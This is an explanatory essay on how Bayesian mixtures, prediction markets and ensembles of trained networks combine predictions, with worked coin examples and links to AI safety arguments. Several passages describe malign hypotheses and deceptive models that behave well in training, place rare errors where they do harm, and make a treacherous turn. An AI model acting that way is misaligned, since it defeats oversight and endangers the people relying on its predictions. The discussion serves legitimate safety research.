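# Mixtures of hypotheses and ensembles of trained predictors: what the difference means for malign subagents and for detecting deception

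## What the terms mean and why the difference matters for safety

A Bayesian mixture and an ensemble both combine many predictions into one. A Bayesian mixture starts with a list of prediction rules, gives each a weight, and shifts weight towards the rules that predict well. An ensemble is a set of separately trained models, such as neural networks, whose outputs somebody averages or compares, usually with equal weight. A prediction market is closer to a mixture, because traders who bet well gain wealth and so more influence over the price, which serves as the market's prediction. The difference matters to AI safety researchers because some of their main arguments about harmful components inside a good predictor began as arguments about mixtures, but the systems they now worry about are mostly neural networks.

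### A forecasting task and its vocabulary

A *hypothesis* is a fixed rule that assigns probabilities to observations. For example, one hypothesis about daily rain gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Another gives an 80% chance that tomorrow will match today, whether wet or dry. The second rule's forecast depends on the weather so far, but the rule never changes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) uses "model", "environment" and "hypothesis" for the same thing, a probability distribution over what comes next given what came before.

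The *prior* is the weight a hypothesis has before any data arrive. Here, each of the two hypotheses starts with a weight of one half. After a dry day, the next five days are dry, dry, wet, wet, wet. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it gave to this five-day record. That is 0.5⁵, or 0.031, for the coin-flip rule and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.082, for the other. The *posterior* is the new weight of each hypothesis, found by multiplying its prior by its likelihood and rescaling so that the weights add up to one. The posteriors are 28% for the coin-flip rule and 72% for the other.

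*Log loss* scores the same forecasts one day at a time. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. It is 0.22 for an 80% forecast that comes true, 0.69 for a 50% forecast, and 1.61 for an outcome given a 20% probability. Over the five days, the coin-flip rule's total loss is 3.47 and its rival's is 2.50. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the hypothesis with the lower total log loss also has the higher likelihood, and Bayes' rule raises its share.

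A neural network produces its forecasts differently. It has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a *training run*, an algorithm starts from random values and repeatedly makes small changes to them to lower the log loss on data such as ten years of weather records. The result is a *trained predictor*. The computer generates the random choices in a run, including the starting values, from a number called the *random seed*. Ten runs with ten different seeds produce ten predictors that may agree closely on the old records but differ on weather missing from those records. Such weather can occur under *distribution shift*, when the conditions of use differ from those of training, as when the forecaster moves to the coast.

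In a mixture, data move the weights among fixed hypotheses. In an ensemble, data move each member, and the weights stay put.

Both methods end in an average, but the same members can give quite different answers under the two. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) shows this with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is a hypothesis that labels everything inside it "o" and everything outside it "x". An equal vote among the three is right every time. A Bayesian average gradually moves its weight onto one circle, the one most likely to have produced the data on its own, and its accuracy falls as the data grow. Even when two hypotheses have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, all the weight ends up on the slightly better one.

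This happens because the Bayesian average assumes that exactly one hypothesis produced all the data. Its weights express uncertainty about which hypothesis that is, and the uncertainty shrinks with evidence. The weights don't divide the task of prediction among the hypotheses. Bayes' rule itself isn't the cause, because, as Minka points out, it converges on the equal vote when applied to a list of weighted combinations of the circles.

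### Realizability

The mixture of circles lacked the true rule. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those considered, with weight above zero. It is the only restriction Rathmanner and Hutter impose on the list, and it gives a strong guarantee. In a world without chance, the total probability that the mixture gives to things that do not happen, summed over all future days, never exceeds ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If that weight is one in a million, the limit is about 13.8. In worlds with chance, a bound of the same size limits the expected gap between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities.

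Statisticians have found the same dependence. Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking When Model Approximation Error Cannot Be Ignored*, compared Bayesian averaging with stacking, a method that chooses weights by testing the models on data held back from fitting. Bayesian averaging is never worse when the true model is on the list and the noise is moderate, but this is no longer guaranteed when the true model is missing. Rushing (2025), in *Peirce in the Machine*, examines why "mixture of experts" models, which pool specialised predictors and are not Bayesian mixtures despite the name, often beat Bayesian methods that have stronger guarantees. Rushing attributes this to the pooled experts' ability to express more functions, which fits what happened with the circles.

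In 2021, AI safety researchers disagreed about how much realizability one may assume. Michael Cohen, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presented a learner that imitates a human demonstrator, and assumed that the learner gives the true model of that person positive prior weight. A common objection to such assumptions is that a computer cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains the computer. Cohen answered that an imitator only has to model the demonstrator, and can be bigger than the demonstrator. Abram Demski disagreed a few months later in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. Even a brain of 100 neurons with ten settings each, which is far too low a figure for a person, has 10<sup>100</sup> possible configurations, and an exact copy would be one of them.

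A prior weight of 10<sup>-100</sup> raises the bound on total error only to about 230, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the inverse weight. But the learner has to run the hypotheses, and running 10<sup>100</sup> of them is impossible. Demski's objection therefore applies more to building the learner, or a close approximation of it, than to the mathematics. The assumption does not translate obviously to a neural network, because a training run keeps no list of weighted hypotheses. The nearest equivalent would be that some setting of the parameters predicts correctly and that training finds it, but the bound for mixtures covers neither condition.

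### Errors at random and errors by choice

Even if the guarantee holds in full, it limits only the total error, not where the errors fall. Suppose the river town closes its flood gates only when the forecaster warns of rain. Over 10,000 days, ten bring a downpour heavy enough to flood the town if the gates are open, and the forecaster is wrong on ten days, an accuracy of 99.9%. If the errors fall at random, the chance that any of them coincides with one of these downpours is about 1%, but if something has chosen where they fall, all ten can. The accuracy is the same in both cases, and an inspector who only counts mistakes on a random thousand days will probably find about one either way.

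Decision theory does account for some errors being worse than others. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a medical test that puts the chance of cancer at 10%, where the doctor should still act as if the patient has it, because missing a cancer does much more harm than needless treatment. They also prove a bound for decisions, with losses scaled so that the worst outcome counts as 1. If the truth has a prior weight of one in a million and a perfectly informed predictor would lose nothing, the mixture's total expected loss can be as high as 27.6 under this bound. That is excellent over an endless run of small forecasts, but if a loss of 1 stands for a town destroyed by a flood, the bound permits an expected loss of 27 towns.

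Demski argues that someone may reasonably believe a prior is close to the best available for prediction and still not trust it for planning, because rare errors can be catastrophic when something selects them adversarially. A guarantee about average accuracy does not rule out such errors. One remedy Demski suggests is to measure accuracy with each case weighted by its importance, but this requires someone to know which cases are important.

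In a mixture, the worry is a *malign hypothesis*, one that predicts well enough to keep its influence and makes errors where they serve some harmful end. (Demski applies the term more widely, to any hypothesis with catastrophic output.) The hypothesis is a fixed rule, but if that rule is a computer program, running it may involve simulating an agent with plans, and the harmful end can belong to that agent. Among trained predictors, the corresponding worry is a *deceptive model*, a trained model that behaves as its trainers want in order to pursue a different goal later. A *treacherous turn* is the moment when either of them stops behaving well. Many writers reserve the phrase for intentional deception, but Demski uses it for any case in which a system performs well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals in use.

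Ordinary distribution shift can look much like deception from the outside. A forecaster trained inland may misjudge sea fog because its records had none, and such mistakes occur wherever the weather is unfamiliar. A deceptive model could use the same change in inputs as a sign that training is over. Demski observes that a strong enough guarantee of good performance on new cases would rule out both kinds of failure, so one can study treacherous turns as a kind of generalisation error without settling what the model intends. However, the guarantee would have to cover the rare important cases, which are the hardest to sample.

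The two kinds of learner also recover differently from a bad prediction. If a malign hypothesis gave a 0.1% chance of rain on the day of the flood and an honest one gave 90%, Bayes' rule cuts the malign hypothesis's weight relative to the honest one by a factor of 900, but only after the flood. An ensemble of finished models makes no such correction until someone retrains or removes a member. But one bad member among ten with equal weights has only a tenth of the weight in the average, however good its record was.

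### Three questions and where they came from

In a mixture, we can ask precisely whether a malign part of the learner can gain control of its predictions, because a hypothesis's control depends on its posterior weight, which it gains by predicting well. A neural network has no list of posterior weights to inspect, and it is not clear in advance what would count as a "part" of it.

The designer of a mixture can write a preference for simplicity into the prior, which helps the simplest hypothesis that fits the data to dominate. In a network, any such preference has to come from the architecture and the training algorithm, and finding out what it is takes research. The UK government's AI Security Institute includes in its list of alignment problems the question of which architectures and training methods most strongly favour helpful models.

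Demski describes a procedure that outputs a prediction only where all its hypotheses agree. To get the hypotheses, a Bayesian could take the hundred with the most weight, and a deep-learning researcher could run training a hundred times from different starting points. The two collections play the same role in the procedure, but one may be more varied than the other. Demski warns that whether a training method gives a safe system is probably "almost entirely correlated" from one run to the next. If so, a hundred runs may all be deceptive in the same way, and disagreement among them may not reveal it.

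These questions go back to 1964, when Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal predictor that is a Bayesian mixture over all computer programs, with shorter programs getting more weight. No computer can run it exactly. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) defines the prior probability of a string as the summed weight of all the programs that print it. The claim in Xu's title comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued around 2016 that some of those programs would simulate whole universes whose inhabitants have reason to tamper with the predictions. Christiano later conceded, in the exchange under Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, that the original post was "pretty unclear", and retold the argument as a story about a civilisation that discovers it lives inside someone else's predictor. The dispute continued, and in April 2025 Cole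 Wyeth, until then a sceptic who thought the ideal predictor's beliefs should simply track reality, reported a partial change of mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*.

The discussion so far concerns mixtures, but the replies to Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* addressed deep learning. Christiano suggested that searching for a neural network is like searching for the *MAP hypothesis*, the single hypothesis with the largest posterior weight, and that efficient algorithms will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in mathematical learning theory, replied that efficient algorithms can probably consider several plausible hypotheses at once, but added that she could "only speculate" about neural networks.

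## Working out what a mixture, a market and an ensemble predict

Rules A, B and C are three hypotheses about a coin that may be biased. On every flip, rule A gives heads a probability of 0.9, rule B gives 0.6 and rule C gives 0.2. After 100 flips with 80 heads, three ways of combining these rules put the chance of heads on the next flip at 0.57, 0.80 and 0.90.

### The Bayesian mixture

A mixture's forecast is the weighted sum of its members' forecasts. Before any flips, each rule has a weight of one third, so the forecast for heads is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3, or 0.567.

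If the first flip lands heads, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the rule gave to heads. The products are 0.300, 0.200 and 0.067. They add up to 0.567, the mixture's own forecast, and dividing by this total gives new weights of 0.529, 0.353 and 0.118. The next forecast is then 0.712. The same update applies after every flip:

new weight = old weight × (probability the rule gave to the outcome) ÷ (probability the mixture gave to the outcome)

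A rule therefore gains weight only when it gave the outcome a higher probability than the mixture did. Rule B gains weight after the first head, because it gave heads a probability of 0.6 and the mixture gave 0.567. It would lose weight after a second head, because by then the mixture's forecast is 0.712.

Suppose the first ten flips contain eight heads. Rule A gives any such sequence a probability of 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or 0.0043. Rule B gives it 0.0027 and rule C gives it 0.0000016. The posterior weights are then 0.616, 0.384 and 0.0002, and the mixture's forecast is 0.785. An equal average of the three rules is still 0.567, because its weights don't depend on the data.

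Rule C has almost no influence now, but eleven tails in a row would give it the largest weight of the three. Its weight would reach zero only if it had assigned zero probability to something that happened.

### Where the log(1/*w*) bound comes from

The mixture's probability for a whole record is the product of the probabilities it forecast for each observed flip. This equals the average of the rules' probabilities for the record, weighted by their prior weights. For the ten flips it is (0.0043 + 0.0027 + 0.0000016) / 3, or 0.0023.

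No term in this sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term. If a rule has prior weight *w* and gives the record probability *P*, the mixture gives the record at least *w* × *P*. This is *multiplicative dominance*. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns it into a statement about log loss:

mixture's total log loss ≤ rule's total log loss + ln(1/*w*)

Rule A's loss over the ten flips is 5.45. Its prior weight *w* is one third, so ln(1/*w*) is 1.10 and the mixture's loss cannot exceed 6.55. The mixture's actual loss is 6.06. Its excess over any rule's loss is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of that rule's posterior weight to its prior weight. For rule A, this is ln(0.616 / 0.333), or 0.61. The excess can reach 1.10 only if rule A ends up with all the weight.

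If rule A is true, the mixture's total excess loss is at most 1.10, however long the flipping continues. Over 1,000 flips, that is an average of at most about a thousandth per flip. The same inequality gives the bound that Rathmanner and Hutter state on errors in a world without chance. In such a world the true hypothesis has no log loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most ln(1/*w*). A forecast that gives probability *q* to something that does not happen has a log loss of at least *q*.

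The derivation assumes nothing about how the flips are generated. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) prove the bound for a betting market and note that it holds even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. But the bound compares the mixture with one rule at a time, so if every rule on the list is poor, it guarantees only that the mixture will do little worse than the best of them.

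### A market that makes the same forecasts

We can treat the three rules as bettors with $100 each. A heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and a tails ticket pays $1 if it lands tails. Each bettor splits all its money between the two tickets in proportion to its probabilities for heads and tails, so A puts $90 on heads and $10 on tails, B puts $60 and $40, and C puts $20 and $80.

The bettors have put $170 of the $300 on heads. The market must pay out exactly what it took in, whichever way the coin lands, so it sells 300 heads tickets for $170, or 56.7 cents each. This price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, and equals the mixture's first forecast.

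If the coin lands heads, A's winning tickets turn its $90 into $158.82, while B ends up with $105.88 and C with $35.29. Their shares of the $300 total are now 0.529, 0.353 and 0.118, the same as the posterior weights after one head. In general, a bettor's wealth is multiplied by the probability it gave to the outcome divided by the price of that outcome. This is Bayes' rule, with wealth in place of weight and the price in place of the mixture's forecast.

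Dividing money this way is equivalent to *Kelly betting*, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and so the long-run growth rate. In the more familiar version of the rule, a bettor who gives heads a probability *p* when the price is a lower *m* stakes the fraction (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) of its wealth on heads and keeps the rest. A would therefore stake $76.92 and keep $23.08. The two versions agree because a heads ticket and a tails ticket together are always worth $1, so A's 23.08 tails tickets and an equal number of its heads tickets are worth the same as $23.08 in cash.

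In a market, the log(1/*w*) bound follows from the conservation of money. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a bettor who starts with a share *w* of the money ends with a share *w* × e<sup>*L* − *L*ᵢ</sup>, where *L* is the market's total log loss and *L*ᵢ is the bettor's. No share can exceed 1, so *L* is at most *L*ᵢ + log(1/*w*).

They also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors whose fixed beliefs were spread at random between 0 and 1. The price still closely followed the observed frequency of the event, because money moved to the bettors whose beliefs were near that frequency. After ten successes in fifteen trials, the distribution of wealth matched the Bayesian posterior almost perfectly.

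A real prediction market may not behave this way, because the result assumes that bettors stake the full Kelly amount, ignore their own effect on the price, and do not treat the price as evidence of what others know.

### One rule or a combination of rules

Suppose the coin is flipped until there are 100 flips in total, 80 of them heads. Rule A now has a weight of 0.991 and rule B has 0.009, so the mixture's forecast is 0.897. Weights of two thirds on A and one third on B would have given a forecast of exactly 0.8, the observed frequency of heads, but ten times as much data has moved the mixture's forecast away from 0.8.

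Over the 100 flips, the mixture's total log loss is 55.6, compared with 50.0 for a constant forecast of 0.8. The bound still holds, because it compares the mixture with the best single rule, rule A, which had a loss of 54.5. At this frequency of heads, rule A's loss is about 0.044 per flip higher than the constant forecast's. Since the mixture now follows rule A, the gap between the mixture and the constant forecast will keep growing.

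Small differences in the data determine which rule gets most of the weight. With 75 heads instead of 80, rule B would have had almost all of it and the forecast would have been 0.604. The two rules tie when heads come up about 77% of the time, and above or below that rate the mixture gradually moves to one of them.

Minka calls this "soft model selection". If one of the three rules generated all the data, a forecast near 0.9 is correct, because only A comes close to explaining 80 heads. But the weight of 0.991 depends on that assumption, and A and B may both describe the coin poorly.

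Choosing a rule and combining rules differ in the order of two operations. The Bayesian mixture multiplies each rule's probabilities over all the flips, then adds up the results. A fixed combination adds up the rules' probabilities on each flip, then multiplies over the flips. Under the mixture, a single rule must therefore explain the whole record, whereas under the fixed combination A and B can jointly explain every flip.

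As in Minka's example of the circles, Bayes' rule can find the combination if it is on the list of hypotheses. If we add a rule D that always gives heads a probability of 0.8, and start all four rules with a weight of a quarter, then after the 100 flips rule D has 98.8% of the weight and the forecast is 0.801. Adding rule D raises the limit on excess loss by 0.29 (from ln 3 to ln 4) but reduces the actual loss by more than 4. In the simulated market of 100 bettors, the price stayed near the observed frequency because the bettors' beliefs were so close together that at least one was always near it.

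*Stacking*, which Clarke compared with Bayesian averaging, reaches the combination without adding rules, by choosing the weights that make the average itself as accurate as possible. For the coin, any weights that give a forecast of 0.8 are equally good, such as two thirds on A and one third on B, or six sevenths on A and one seventh on C. When the rules' forecasts vary from case to case, the data usually narrow down the choice of weights.

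| | No flips yet | 8 heads in 10 | 80 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture, or market of full Kelly bettors | 0.567 | 0.785 | 0.897 |
| Equal average of the three rules | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| Average with fitted weights | no data to fit | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The fitted weights are the same for eight heads in ten as for 80 in 100, because they depend only on the frequency of heads. The Bayesian weights also depend on the amount of data, so the mixture is more cautious when there is little data. After a single head, the most accurate average puts all the weight on rule A and forecasts 0.9, while the mixture forecasts 0.712.

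Stacking uses held-back data because a member that had memorised its training data would otherwise look like the best predictor and get most of the weight. Nobody fitted the three coin rules to data, so none of them can gain weight this way.

### Other bettors and other averages

A market can also reach the combination if the same bettors, with the same beliefs, time their bets differently. *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, Millin and Geras, 2012) compares two schemes. In the first, bettors stake all their wealth on one case at a time and collect their winnings before the next, which gives Bayes' rule. In the second, each bettor divides its wealth equally among all the cases and bets on them at once.

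For the ten flips, one round of the second scheme changes the shares from a third each to 0.439, 0.344 and 0.217 and raises the price from 0.567 to 0.645. Repeating the round with the same flips brings the price to 0.8. A bettor in this scheme never stakes all its money on one flip, so B can profit on the tails, where A did badly, without first having to keep its money through a long run of heads.

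Cautious betting has a similar effect. Barbu and Lay (2011), in *An Introduction to Artificial Prediction Markets for Classification*, let each bettor divide a fixed fraction of its wealth between the outcomes and keep the rest. If the fraction is 1, the update is Bayes' rule. If it is small and the market goes through the data many times, the wealth shares approach the weights that make the average most accurate, as in stacking.

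*Fractional Kelly betting*, which Beygelzimer and colleagues study, gives the same arithmetic when all bettors use the same fraction. Gamblers often stake only part of the Kelly amount to limit their risk. A bettor who stakes a fifth of it acts like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is a weighted average, with one fifth of the weight on the first bettor's own belief and four fifths on the market price. With three such bettors, a first head raises the price from 0.567 to only 0.596, compared with 0.712 for full Kelly bettors.

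If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, neither of these cautious versions of A and B ever drives the other out. When either has nearly all the money, the price is so far from 0.8 that the other grows richer on average. The price hovers around 0.8 without settling. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues with 100 such bettors, the price stayed volatile and tracked a weighted frequency in which each trial counted 4% less than the one after it. Wealth was also spread much more evenly than a Bayesian posterior would be. A market therefore need not concentrate influence on one participant, even after a lot of data.

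So far every price has been an ordinary average. That depends on the bettors' *utility function*, the value they place on each level of wealth. Storkey (2011), in *Machine Learning Markets*, works out what happens under three of them:

- With logarithmic utility, which is that of Kelly bettors, the price is the average of beliefs weighted by wealth.
- With linear utility and no borrowing, each bettor puts everything on the ticket that looks the better bargain. For an event with two outcomes, the price is the median belief, again weighted by wealth.
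- With exponential utility, which allows unlimited debt, the size of a bet does not depend on the bettor's wealth. The price is the geometric mean of the beliefs, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

For the three coin rules with equal wealth, the average is 0.567, and the median and geometric mean are both 0.6. If C's probability for heads drops from 0.2 to 0.001, the average falls to 0.500 and the geometric mean to 0.19, while the median stays at 0.6. In the geometric-mean market, one nearly certain bettor can therefore nearly veto an outcome, whatever its past record, because wealth has no effect on the price. The parallel between wealth and posterior weight holds only for some kinds of bettor.

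### Traders who bet on only a few questions

The bettors so far assign a probability to every flip, as a Bayesian hypothesis must, but a trader in a market can choose not to bet on most questions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this freedom central to a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

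Ordinary probability theory does not allow such uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner with limited time cannot meet that standard, so Garrabrant and colleagues replace it with a weaker one, which they state in terms of a market.

Each day the reasoner publishes prices between $0 and $1 for mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and $0 if it is false. A slow, reliable process, such as a program that searches for proofs, adds to a list of established theorems. A *trader* is a procedure that looks at the prices so far and places buy and sell orders. It *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings, judged by what could still be true given the theorems to date, can grow without limit while its possible losses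 stay within some fixed amount. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader that runs in polynomial time, a standard definition of an efficient program, can exploit the market.

In one of their examples, a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, for a net cost of $2.47. These holdings are worth $3 if the conjecture is true and $4 if it is false, so the trader profits either way. If the market kept offering such trades, the trader could exploit it.

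The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all the efficient traders and admits them gradually, with a limit on each one's losses and smaller stakes for those further down the list. It then combines their orders into those of one large trading firm, and sets prices so that the firm can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, which keeps its total gain below $1. Because prices and orders depend on each other, the algorithm needs orders that vary smoothly with the price. Otherwise a trader could buy a statement whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell it whenever it cost more, and there might be no price at which the market balanced.

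The algorithm is computable, unlike Solomonoff's predictor, but it is far too slow to use. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, states a form of multiplicative dominance for it. In the limit of unlimited time, a logical inductor gives every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that a universal mixture like Solomonoff's gives it. The market therefore predicts as well as the mixture, up to a constant, although its traders are not hypotheses about the world.

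*Logical Induction* includes "keep the experts small" among its lessons. In a Bayesian mixture every expert predicts the data, but a trader might only check whether the prices of a statement and its negation add up to $1, and buy both when they cost less. It makes money without any view on which is true. Since such a trader may have no probabilities of its own, the price is no longer the weighted average of the participants' beliefs that it was with the Kelly bettors.

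Scientific laws are often partial in the same way. A comment under the LessWrong post *towards a formal scientific epistemology* points out that the conservation of energy does not predict the half-life of tritium. To enter a Bayesian mixture, the law would need added assumptions about tritium and everything else, and errors in those assumptions would count against the law.

A hypothesis can lose a lot of weight because it has to predict everything. Suppose someone flips the coin once a day and it usually lands heads 80% of the time, but on the first of each month they use a different coin, which lands heads only 20% of the time. One program models the swap correctly but has no information about the other days. As a hypothesis, it must still give a forecast for those days. If it assigns heads a probability of 0.5 on them, then in a typical 30-day month it loses weight relative to rule A by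 a factor of about 19, even though rule A's forecast for the first is badly wrong.

As a Kelly bettor, the program can stay out of the market for 29 days and lose nothing. If rule A has nearly all the money, a bet on heads costs 90 cents and a bet on tails costs 10 cents. On the first of the month, the program's wealth grows eightfold if tails comes up and shrinks by 78% if heads does. Over many months this compounds to about fourfold growth per month, until the program is rich enough to move the price on that day. A mixture could imitate this if the program copied the mixture's forecast on the other days, since the program's weight would then stay the same. But a rule that copies the mixture depends on all the other members, so it is no longer a self-contained hypothesis.

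Storkey describes "niche agents" of roughly this kind, which accept the market's forecasts for all but a few variables. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) extends the idea from forecasts to actions. In its "wide market", the state of the world consists of separate goods, such as a quantity of iron ore, and each agent values and transforms only the goods it owns, so no agent has to value the world as a whole.

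Barbu and Lay built a small classifier from six such specialists to tell whether a point lies inside a triangle. Each specialist bet only on points on one side of one edge. Three of them covered regions entirely outside the triangle and were always right. The other three were often wrong and ended up with little money. But only those three bet on points inside the triangle, and they agreed, so they set the price there by themselves. The market classified all 2,000 test points correctly. A participant with little wealth can therefore control the price wherever richer participants do not bet, which matters for whether a trader could manipulate a market.

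### Ensembles of trained predictors

The equal average of the three coin rules stays at 0.567 however the coin lands. Unlike these arbitrary rules, the members of a real ensemble are trained on data before they are averaged.

One common method, *bagging*, trains each member of an ensemble on a different random sample of the data. Suppose three simple predictors estimate the chance of heads, each from its own sample of 100 flips drawn at random with repetition from the original 100. Their estimates might be 0.76, 0.81 and 0.84. The equal average is 0.803, which is close to the observed frequency and requires no change to the weights. Some researchers treat an ensemble of neural networks as an approximation to a Bayesian mixture over parameter settings, but the equal weights do not come from Bayes' rule.

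An ensemble can also be seen as a market in which everyone always has the same amount of money. Barbu and Lay show this for the *random forest*, a widely used ensemble of decision trees. Letting the trees gain and lose wealth can improve the forest. Storkey and colleagues let trees from random forests trade on seven standard classification tasks, and the market gave better probabilities than the forest on all seven. They used the scheme with simultaneous bets and made the bettors more averse to risk than Kelly bettors. This greater aversion to risk gives more influence to outcomes on which the bettors agree.

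They separated the two effects on only one task, recognising printed letters, and there the change in utility function helped more than the changes in wealth. The trees were all about equally good, so there was little to gain from favouring some over others. Storkey and colleagues found that adjusting the wealth is much more useful when some members predict poorly. Equal weights are reasonable for members from the same training procedure but risky for a mixed collection.

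In all these methods except the markets with specialists, a member has the same weight on every case. By contrast, Rushing describes a mixture of experts as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input, so one expert may dominate on some cases and have no influence on others. The experts and the function that sets their weights are also trained together.

Rushing compared Bayesian averages of straight-line models with mixtures of two to four straight-line experts, on data from curves of increasing complexity. The mixtures of experts did as well or better every time, and the gap was widest on the more complex curves. A Bayesian average of straight lines is always another straight line, whatever the weights, while a mixture of experts can follow a bend by using different lines for different parts of the range.

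Disagreement among the members also means something different in each case. After 100 flips, rules A and B in the Bayesian mixture still predict 0.9 and 0.6, and only their weights have changed. The three bagged predictors did not start with fixed predictions, and the gap of 0.08 between the highest and the lowest comes from chance differences between their training samples. With 10,000 flips, they would probably be within about 0.01 of each other. If all those flips came from a period when the coin was behaving unusually, the predictions would be just as close together but all wrong.

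## Deciding which of these a trained neural network resembles

Researchers have described a trained neural network in at least four ways: as one hypothesis that training adjusted step by step, as one random draw from a posterior, as a bag of hypotheses that competed inside the network, and as a machine that computes a mixture each time it runs. An argument about mixtures may hold under one description and fail under another. Several descriptions can be true of the same network, because some concern training and others concern what the trained network does with its input.

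### One hypothesis, adjusted step by step

The small changes in a training run usually come from *gradient descent*, which computes whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss, and adjusts it accordingly. *Stochastic* gradient descent uses a small random batch of the data at each step, which adds noise to the adjustments.

Suppose a predictor for the coin has a single parameter, the probability of heads, which starts at 0.5. If 80% of the flips are heads, training moves the parameter in small steps to about 0.8, a forecast that none of the three rules makes. On the way it passes 0.6, which is rule B's forecast, but rule B never has a weight, because the computer stores only one number and overwrites it at each step.

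Demski contrasts learners that hold many hypotheses, such as Bayesian mixtures, with gradient descent, which modifies a single hypothesis. Unlike a mixture, gradient descent does not give each rival hypothesis its own score, so an argument that depends on competition must also show what is competing. Demski allows that gradient descent may approximate Bayesian learning in some sense.

Christiano's comparison of network training to a search for the MAP hypothesis has a mathematical basis. The loss often includes a penalty for large parameters. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) covers the case where this penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. The total loss then corresponds to minus the logarithm of the posterior, under a prior in which each parameter is normally distributed around zero, so the parameters with the lowest total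 loss have the highest posterior density.

Gradient descent only moves downhill from its starting point, so runs from different starting points can end in different places, whereas an exact MAP search would give the same answer each time. The most probable parameters also need not produce the most probable behaviour. If one parameter setting has 2% of the posterior weight, and fifty others have 1% each but all make the same predictions as one another, those predictions have 50% of the weight in total. A search for the single most probable setting would still choose the one with 2%.

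The single-hypothesis account correctly describes the training algorithm. It would still be a poor guide to what training produces if a posterior predicted how often different runs end in different behaviours, or if a finished network revised its forecasts as a mixture does. Researchers have looked for evidence of both.

### One draw from a posterior

After eight heads in ten flips, rule A has a posterior weight of 0.616 and rule B has 0.384. A MAP search always returns rule A. A random draw from the posterior returns rule A about six times in ten and rule B otherwise, so the average forecast over many draws approaches the mixture's forecast of 0.785. If training a network amounts to drawing from a posterior, one network is a sample from the mixture, and an ensemble approximates the whole mixture.

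The noise in stochastic gradient descent gives a theoretical reason to expect this. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, if the steps and batches are small enough, the parameters wander, and their long-run distribution is a *tempered* posterior. The lower the temperature of this distribution, the more strongly it favours the best-fitting parameters. For the coin rules, which have equal priors, a temperature of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a temperature of 0.1 raises rule A's share from 62% to 99%. Gradient descent without noise is the limit at temperature zero, where only the best fit remains. In this theory, the MAP search and the posterior draw differ only in temperature.

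In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the idea by training a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits until it labelled every one correctly as odd or even. They then recorded its labels for 100 new images and treated each different set of 100 labels as a different function, which gives about 10<sup>30</sup> possible functions. They repeated the training a million times from different random starting values and counted how often each function appeared.

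For comparison, Mingard and colleagues estimated the Bayesian posterior. If one repeatedly chose a network's parameters at random and kept only the networks that labelled all 10,000 training images correctly, the posterior probability of a function would be its share of the networks kept. Sampling this way is infeasible, so they used a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions that exactly matches that of a randomly initialised network if the network is infinitely wide.

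The two distributions were very similar. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in each, and their individual probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The functions found by both methods made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other training algorithms, with images of clothing and with film reviews. In a follow-up, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a Bayesian calculation also captured the main behaviour of trained networks under two different priors, one of which gave more weight to complex functions.

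This is good evidence about the common outcomes of training, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. Two networks that agree on the 100 test images count as the same function, even if one behaves very differently on an unusual input. Mingard and colleagues also could not measure how often training produces functions with many errors, because none appeared, and they only conjecture that the match extends to those functions.

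Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, avoided the Gaussian-process approximation by drawing parameters at random and keeping the networks that fit the training data. This is practical only for tiny data sets, because a function that labels images at random has one chance in 65,536 of getting 16 two-way labels right, and each further image halves that chance. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, the randomly drawn networks were right on 82.8% of new images and the trained ones on 96.3%.

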